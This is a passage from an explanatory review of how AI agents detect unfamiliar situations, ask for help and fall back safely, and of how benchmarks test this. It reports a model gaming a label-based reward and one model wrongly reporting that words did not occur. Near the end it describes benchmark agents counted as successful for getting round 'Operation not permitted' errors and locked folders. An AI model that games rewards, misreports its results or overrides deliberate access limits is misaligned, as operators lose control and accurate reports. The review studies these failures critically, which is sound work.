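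Stopping also caused more disruption as more cars did it. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistants treat each car as independent. The figure of 12 for the delivery robot also leaves out interactions between robots, because 30 robots parked in the corridors of an emergency department would obstruct one another and the staff.

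Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began an update that gives the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This resembles the single answer for all 30 robots, since the company supplies the context once and the cars should need fewer confirmations.

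### Whether an alarm comes in time

An alarm improves safety only if it comes early enough for another action to prevent the harm. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They trained the arm's policy until it succeeded about 99% of the time, froze it, and fitted three detectors to 100 ordinary episodes. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five disturbances and counted those in which the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

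For each fall, they replayed the episode and switched to a fallback, which was to stop moving the arm, at earlier and earlier steps until the fall no longer happened. This gave the last step at which an alarm could still have prevented the fall. The table shows the results for PEDM, the transition-model detector, with a threshold that 1% of ordinary scores exceed.

| Disturbance | Falls in 100 episodes | Preventable falls | AUROC | Share of all falls caught in time | False-positive rate |
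|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

AUROC was a poor guide to safety. It was 0.98 for the moving box, but PEDM caught only 29% of the falls in time, mainly because stopping the arm could not have prevented most of them. For the box near the table's edge, AUROC was much lower, but PEDM caught 75%. Across the five disturbances, the three detectors caught an average of 52% to 65% of falls in time.

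The false-positive rate here is roughly the share of the other episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. These episodes really were unusual, but the arm often completed its task. For example, it moved the sphere to the target in 56 of 100 episodes, although PEDM would have interrupted nearly all of them. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are too sensitive and do not show whether an unusual situation is dangerous.

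With the heavy box, acting on every PEDM alarm would have prevented about 13 falls and interrupted about 39 of the 70 episodes without a fall. This is worthwhile only if a fall is more than three times as bad as an interruption, which is probably true when the robot carries a bag of blood but may not be when it carries a box of bandages.

Across all five disturbances, PEDM would have caught about 122 of the 198 falls in time (62%), or about 81% of the 151 preventable ones. This is a substantial improvement, but the estimate comes from one task and one trained policy. Haider and colleagues also calculated the number of useful alarms afterwards and did not test a complete system in which an alarm triggers the fallback.

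### What theory promises an agent that asks

An agent that can ask for help may be able to learn in a new context without trying dangerous actions itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this is possible. At each step, the agent observes its situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. An action y has a probability μ(x, y) of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never observes this probability.

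The chance of avoiding a catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities over all steps. This makes the problem harder than ordinary learning, where it is enough for the average error to become small. An agent with a risk of only 0.1% per step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding a catastrophe minus the agent's own. Over a long enough period, a good algorithm should bring both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor towards zero.

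The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, then for any other situation x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. So following advice from a nearby situation can add only a little risk. In an example from a follow-up paper, a spot of 3 millimetres on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as one of 3.1 millimetres.

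That assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, and the right action in one group reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and the agent makes a million decisions spread evenly over them. If it asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, which account for 900,000 decisions. If half of those are wrong and each wrong one carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about

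exp(−450,000 / 40,000) ≈ 1 in 77,000

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy, and lower the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers.
2. Use the weights to propose an action for the present situation.
3. Find the nearest earlier situation in which the agent asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
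4. If it is too far away, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random now and then, so that it keeps learning. For T steps and situations described by n numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Without help, such an agent could have to choose between an action that leads to high rewards forever and one that leads to low rewards forever, with no way to tell which is which. The paper proves that an agent with a mentor can eventually earn nearly as much per step as the mentor would, while asking for help less and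 less often.

The guarantees improve very slowly when situations are complex. In the follow-up paper, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each situation. To cut the bound to a tenth, the agent has to run 10²ⁿ⁺² times as long, which is 10,000 times as long when n is 1 and 10⁵² times as long when n is 25, as for the robot arm. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent may do far better, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with some data would help considerably. They describe their bounds as only barely good enough and the algorithm as not ready for practical use.

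The algorithm must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. This requirement can fail when the rules change. If the robot's description of its situation leaves out the incident, the measured distance between the stretcher corridor tonight and last week is zero, so the robot follows last week's advice and drives in without asking. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers at once, so it limits the number of questions but doesn't account for a queue.

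### Learning when to hand over

An agent also has to decide when to take control back. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back. At each step, a coordination policy gives control either to a "novice", which knows only the training tasks, or to an expert that can do the new ones. Each step under the expert reduces the reward by a share α of the average reward per step, and they vary α to represent smaller and larger penalties for using an expert.

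The coordination policy has no access to the expert or the new tasks during training, so Danesh and colleagues choose between candidate policies by simulating the handover. They train a weaker novice on a few of the training tasks and let the ordinary novice act as its expert. The method is practical for developers who cannot rehearse with real operators, but it requires a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, which developers would have to guess for a context that nobody foresaw.

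Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed substantially worse than a policy trained with access to the expert and the new tasks. They attribute this gap to the simple kinds of policy the methods use, not to the simulated handover.

### Choosing a fallback

If no operator can answer in time, the agent needs a fallback, and the best one depends on what has gone wrong. A delivery drone with a failing motor should land immediately unless it is above a motorway. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which a fast detector checks every observation. When the detector raises an alarm, a slower language model assesses the anomaly's significance and selects a recovery plan.

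The drone keeps moving while the model computes an answer. In a simulated package delivery, the drone's average speed was about 2.5 metres per second. If the model needed 2 seconds, the drone would travel about 5 metres before the answer arrived, and might no longer be able to reach a landing site that was within reach at the time of the alarm. The system therefore allows for the delay when it plans the flight, so that the recovery plans stay possible until the model has chosen one.

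The paper compared this design in 500 scenarios with two other planners, one that ignored the delay and one that looked for a recovery plan only after detecting a dangerous event. The planner that ignored the delay was only mildly better than the one that started late, and the paper stresses the benefit of allowing for the delay. These results are about timing in simulation, and they are weaker evidence on whether a language model chooses well in a context that is also new to the model.

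Any fallback may be untested in the new context, because developers usually write fallbacks in advance. Many robots run on behaviour trees, which arrange actions and conditions in branches, and Rostamnia and colleagues note that the recovery branches must often already be in the tree. A branch that stops the delivery robot where it is may be harmless on a ward, but in the emergency department it could leave the robot in front of the resuscitation room.

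In the robot-arm experiment, the box fell in 198 episodes. In 47 of them, stopping the arm did not prevent the fall, however early it stopped, so even a perfect detector would not have helped. In 41 of those 47, the box was moving by itself, so holding the arm still did not keep it on the table.

Developers can include this risk in the calculation. Suppose that stopping costs 12 if it works, but has a probability q of causing harm worth another 200. Its expected cost is then

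12 + 200q

which is more than the cost of continuing (20) if q is above 4%. An agent that treats its fallback as safe by definition would overlook this.

Fallbacks are still useful despite this objection, because a simple fallback depends on fewer conditions than a trained policy and developers can therefore test it in a wider range of contexts. Haider and colleagues describe a proposed architecture that relies on this, in which a monitor decides whether the learned component or a safe fallback is in control. The architecture's designers argue that only the recovery system then needs certification. It would be sensible to test the delivery robot's stopping in every part of the hospital, including areas it is not supposed to enter.

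### Confirming and withdrawing what the agent has inferred

Once the robot has an answer, it can store it in its representation of the context, but the answer may be wrong or may soon be out of date. New entries should therefore be provisional until somebody with the right knowledge or authority confirms them. The appropriate person differs from entry to entry. One workable division for the hospital is

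| Entry | Who confirms it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The robot needs 1 metre to stop | The robot, by braking several times | When new measurements no longer fit |
| The corridor is reserved | The manager in charge of the incident | When the manager ends the incident |
| Blood goes before scheduled medicines | The dispatcher | When the dispatcher restores the usual order |
| The robot may call out patients' names | The person responsible for privacy | With the incident |
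| The robot may work in the emergency department | The makers, after tests | If tests or accidents show that it is unsafe |

The last entry needs a slower procedure because it changes the conditions in which the robot is meant to work. For similar decisions, safety engineers already write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. According to Hodge and colleagues, somebody must approve the safety case before release, and the developers must maintain it while the system is in use. An update strategy sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem. A manager can therefore confirm that an incident is in force tonight, but doing so does not make the emergency department a tested context.

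An entry that only restricts the robot can take effect while it is provisional, since a mistake usually causes only some delay. An entry that permits more should wait for confirmation, much as Shi and colleagues require approval for new permissions. Waymo's messages about power cuts permit more because they make cars more decisive, so a false or outdated message could be dangerous. The company has not described how it will withdraw these messages as power returns district by district.

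The cost rule can also indicate when to check an entry again. Suppose a manager has just confirmed that the corridor is reserved. If closures last three hours on average, as before, the probability that this one is still in force after t hours without news is e^(−t/3). With the costs above, asking becomes cheaper than avoiding the corridor when this probability falls below 75%, which takes

−3 × ln(0.75) ≈ 0.86 hours, or about 52 minutes

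If nobody can answer, the robot should keep avoiding the corridor until the probability falls below 6%, which takes about 8.4 hours. That wait is much longer than the average closure because entering a reserved corridor is far worse than stopping.

When an entry ends, the robot should return to the entry that applied before it, because deleting "blood goes before scheduled medicines" might leave it with no order of priority. Copies of the entry and conclusions drawn from it must also be withdrawn. Other robots may have received the entry, and the dispatcher's software may have planned tomorrow's routes around the closed corridor. Each entry therefore needs a source, a time and a list of whatever depends on it. A robot that is out of contact when the manager ends the incident will not receive the withdrawal, so every temporary entry also needs an expiry time, after which the robot must ask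 again before relying on it.

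## Testing detection and representation together

Developers can test a detector and a record of constraints separately, find that both work, and still release a robot that drives into the stretcher corridor. Suppose the delivery robot detects 90% of major incidents. When testers tell it which context it is in, it retrieves the right constraints 90% of the time, and when they give it the right constraints, it obeys them 90% of the time. If the three kinds of failure are independent, all three steps succeed in

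0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of incidents. If the failures never coincide, the share is only 70%.

An agent can correctly detect a new context and still end up with the wrong constraints. For example, the robot may notice that the emergency department is unusual but retrieve its record of a fire drill. The constraints in that record are to leave the main corridors and use the side passages, which include the corridor reserved for stretchers.

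The agent can also retrieve the right constraints too late. Suppose the robot will reach the corridor in 10 seconds. If detection takes 8 seconds and retrieval takes 5, each meets the deadline alone, but together they miss it by 3 seconds. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a similar problem in an agent that plays Monopoly. The agent's reasoning component was excellent at detecting and characterising changes in internal tests, but it could take a very long time to run.

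### Measures for the whole chain

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean detection rate | Share of trials in which the agent's first alarm comes after the change |
| Time to spare | Time between the agent applying the right constraints and the last moment at which they could prevent harm |
| Constraint recall | Share of the constraints that apply in the new context that the agent identifies |
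| Violation rate | Share of trials in which the agent breaks a constraint that applies |
| Over-conservatism rate | Share of low-risk trials in which the agent refuses, stops or asks unnecessarily |
| Performance drop | Task success before the change minus success after it |
| Whole-chain success | Share of trials in which the agent detects the change, applies the right constraints in time and takes a suitable action |

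Constraint recall and the two rates below it come from Zhou and colleagues, who also propose checking whether a system recognises who is affected besides the user. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents, measures performance immediately after the change and again after the agent has adapted. Performance immediately after the change matters more for a robot carrying blood, because the robot may not get a second attempt.

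A single outcome score may not show whether an agent detected and understood a novelty. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent on a simulated mission scores 1 if it destroys the target without friendly casualties and 0.5 if it avoids casualties but doesn't destroy the target. The paper takes 0.5 to mean that the agent detected the novelty and understood it just well enough to abort. But an agent that aborted every mission would also score 0.5, without detecting anything.

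### Three test designs

Testers should hold out whole contexts. Suppose the robot's makers record 1,000 journeys in each of 20 parts of the hospital and set aside a random tenth for testing. The robot will then have trained on about 900 journeys from every place in the test. To find out how it copes with a new place, the makers have to keep all the journeys from some parts of the hospital out of training, and also out of decisions such as where to set the detector's threshold.

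A second design uses pairs of cases that look alike but require different behaviour. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, summarising a document is harmless if the document belongs to the user, but may violate privacy if it contains somebody else's data. In another, an agent asked to write an email should draft it in one context and ask for confirmation before sending it in the other. For the delivery robot, both cases could use the same empty corridor, with a message announcing a major incident in only one of them.

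The agent should get credit for a pair only if it handles both cases correctly. A robot that always avoids the corridor is right in half of the cases but passes none of the pairs, and one that tosses a coin passes a quarter of them on average. Such pairs avoid a weakness of ContextAdapt, in which different professions often require the same action. The two cases must contain evidence that distinguishes them, though, or an agent could pass only by luck.

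Testers can also introduce a change partway through a task to see whether the agent abandons a plan that used to work. They should vary when the change happens, because if it always comes at the same point, as in OOD-RL-Bench, a detector can appear to work just by telling late steps from early ones. Some trials should contain no change, so that testers can measure false alarms.

Most such tests make one change per trial. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should get better at handling unexpected changes as it encounters more of them. Testing this would require several changes in succession.

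### SAIL-ON and the changed game of Monopoly

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large programme of such tests called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). It began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists it as complete.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. It criticised research in which the same people develop a solution and invent the novelty that tests it. The programme therefore had some teams build software that generates novel situations, others build the agents, and a government team verify the results. DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable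 output to those that choose from a long prepared list.

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's levels of novelty as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. A computer board game usually enforces its own rules, so an agent that misses a new rule may lose money but usually can't break it. The delivery robot, however, can break a new rule without noticing.

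Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report an independent evaluation of their Monopoly agent. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators introduced a change in one game and kept it for the rest, and the agent's developers did not know which changes were possible. The table gives selected results, in percent. "New classes" means new kinds of property or action, "changed attributes" means changes to values such as rents and mortgage rates, and "changed layout" means that properties moved on the board or to another colour set.

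| Novelty | Detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| New classes, easy | 40 | 20 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| New classes, hard | 48 | 24 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90 | 90 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75 | 20 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Changed layout, hard | 32 | 20 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent won more games than its best competitor in eight of the nine categories of novelty. The exception was hard new classes, even though it detected these twice as often as any competitor. It detected only a third of the hard changes to the layout, but won more games with them than it had without any novelty. Across all nine categories, the correlation between its detection rate and its win rate was only about 0.17, so its detection rate was a poor guide to how well it played.

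The agent's design may explain part of this. It values each position with a formula that uses the current rents and other features of the game, some of which it reads directly from the game state. It can therefore respond quickly to a new rent, but the formula may not have had a suitable way to represent a new kind of property or action. The agent's win rate also depends on its opponents, who may have played badly on the new layout.

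The detection figures need care too. A trial counted as a success only if the agent raised no false alarm before the change. If an agent raises a false alarm in 1% of games and the change comes after game 50, the chance that it has stayed silent until then is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

so even a detector that never misses a change would score only 61%. From the published rates alone, one cannot tell how many failures were missed changes and how many were early alarms.

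The evaluators of the other Monopoly agent went further to keep the test independent by hiding the novelties from its developers, who hid the agent's design from them. The test used more than 20 novelties of each of three types, and the agent's precision was nearly perfect on one type. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so it does not measure how many changes the agent missed.

### Terminal agents whose usual method stops working

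*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The tests change the computer so that a method that used to work now fails, while the instructions and the criterion for success stay the same.

In one task, the agent must count the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so the usual search returns counts of zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini identified the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the files, decoded them and counted correctly. In another, the larger GPT-5.5 also identified the zero counts as suspicious, but repeated the search and reported that the words did not occur.

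The changes came from an automated procedure called AGNI, which uses GPT-5.5 at every stage:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times, and the procedure keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It lists unstated assumptions behind the attempts, such as that a certain folder is writable.
3. It designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions and builds the altered environment.
4. The procedure checks that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one succeeds.
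5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, and every successful one must show that it adapted to the change.

This produced the 345 pairs of original and changed tasks in the final test, drawn from three existing collections. Seven models attempted each task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on the 140 pairs from the first collection, Endless Terminals.

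| Model | Original | Changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 |

On the other two collections, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but about 12 points lower than both on the changed ones.

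To separate detecting a change from responding to it, Singh and colleagues also tested the models with instructions that described the change but didn't say what to do about it. On the Endless Terminals pairs, this recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Knowing about the change therefore helps a great deal, but the models often failed to use that knowledge when they discovered the change themselves. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was unexpected in about 80% of attempts, so a test of recognition alone would have rated them about equally. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and successfully changed its method in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

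The small model Qwen3-8B improved on changed tasks when half of its training tasks were replaced with changed versions of the other half. It went from 11.1% to 29.5% on changed tasks from Endless Terminals that it had not trained on, but only from 2.7% to 5.0% on changed tasks from another collection. AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the tests used new tasks without holding out whole kinds of change.

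Rewarding one step can even lower overall performance. In a version of the training where the model labelled each of its actions, Singh and colleagues added a reward for trying new fixes after an action labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures soon followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the rewarded pattern of labels and commands, and the reward did not depend on whether a diagnosis was correct.

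GPT-5.5 also rated how realistic the changes were, on scales from 1 to 5. It gave an average of 3.77 for whether such a change could occur in practice, with 72% of the changes rated at least 4, and an average of 4.44 for how faithfully the test reproduced the change. But GPT-5.5 had invented the changes itself, so it may consider them plausible for the same reasons that led it to propose them. It rated each change only once, and the paper reports no human ratings for comparison. The final set of changes was also chosen to mix levels of difficulty, so the average drop does not estimate how often ordinary software updates would make an agent fail.

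The study has a more serious limitation when it comes to constraints, because getting past a block can count as success. In one changed task, the usual command for starting a server fails with the message "Operation not permitted", and the successful agent starts the server another way. Singh and colleagues also describe restoring write access to a read-only folder as a suitable adaptation. On a live system, an administrator may have locked such a folder deliberately. An agent trained only on these tasks might learn to treat every prohibition as a fault to repair.

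Paired cases could test for this. In one case, a faulty update has made the folder read-only, and the agent should repair it. In the other, a notice says that the folder is locked for an audit, and the agent should ask before changing anything. Singh and colleagues suggest that their procedure could in future be used to test whether agents respect access boundaries.

### What 60 successes can establish

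Suppose the delivery robot handles all 60 held-out contexts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the contexts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A robot that fails in nearly 1 context in 20 could therefore still get a perfect result. One failure in 60 contexts raises the bound to about 7.7%. To lower it to 1%, the robot would have to handle 299 contexts without a failure. The second Monopoly evaluation had about 20 novelties of each type, so even a perfect score on one type would leave a bound of about 14%.

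Repeating each test does not solve the problem, because runs in the same context are not independent. If the robot's record lacks a constraint, the robot will probably fail in every run where that constraint applies. Running it 100 times in each of the 60 contexts shows how reliably it behaves in each one, but testers have still sampled only 60 contexts. Treating all 6,000 runs as independent gives a bound of 0.05%, which is too low.

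The bound also applies only to contexts drawn in the same way as those 60. Say that all of them involved new floors, lighting or layouts, and that 20% of the new contexts after release involve new rules instead. The robot might fail in all of the latter, so the bound on its overall failure rate is

0.8 × 0.049 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 24%

If the developers fix the robot after a failure and retest it on the same 60 contexts, the calculation no longer holds, because they have fitted the robot to the test.

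### Contexts that nobody thought of

The main objection to all these tests is that designers can only construct contexts they have thought of. The agent may be most likely to fail in contexts that neither its developers nor its testers imagined, and no sample of imagined contexts represents those.

SAIL-ON responded by using independent test authors. This stops developers from preparing for the exact test, but people who know the same domain tend to think of similar changes. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not know the hidden novelties, but they equipped their agent to detect extra dice, extra sides and loaded dice, which are natural guesses for anyone who knows Monopoly.

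Two independent teams can at least estimate how much they have missed. If one lists 40 possible contexts for the hospital and the other lists 30, with 20 on both lists, they have found 50 between them. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the contexts, the first team found 20 out of 30, or two thirds. The total would then be about

40 / (20/30) = 60

which leaves 10 that neither team listed. This is probably too low, because teams with similar training overlook the same things.

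AGNI instead starts from assumptions that an agent relied on. It can find assumptions in the agent's commands that a person might never think to list, such as the encoding of a log file. However, it still depends on GPT-5.5 to recognise the assumption, and it discards any change that GPT-5.5 cannot adapt to. The tests therefore leave out some of the changes that would be most informative about a more capable agent.

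Testers can also have a program generate deliberately odd combinations of attributes, such as a robot that carries blood up a dark ramp while the incident ends. They don't have to imagine each combination, but someone still has to list the attributes. A generator would have found the queue of requests from Waymo's cars only if its attributes had included the number of cars sending requests at once. Very odd combinations may also look artificial, which makes it easier for a language model to recognise the test.

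Monitoring after release can reveal contexts that nobody listed. Operators can also use their log of unexpected situations to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind, with a method called the Good–Turing estimate. If they have recorded 200 situations, and 12 of these are of a kind that occurs only once in the log, that chance is about 12/200, or 6%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay similar and that the operators notice what happens. They will miss a robot that breaks a rule without obvious signs, and some of the situations they do notice will already have caused harm.

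Operators can report each context they discover to the testers, who can reproduce it when testing the next version of the robot. Once developers have used a context to improve the robot, it is no longer held out, so the testers have to keep finding new ones.
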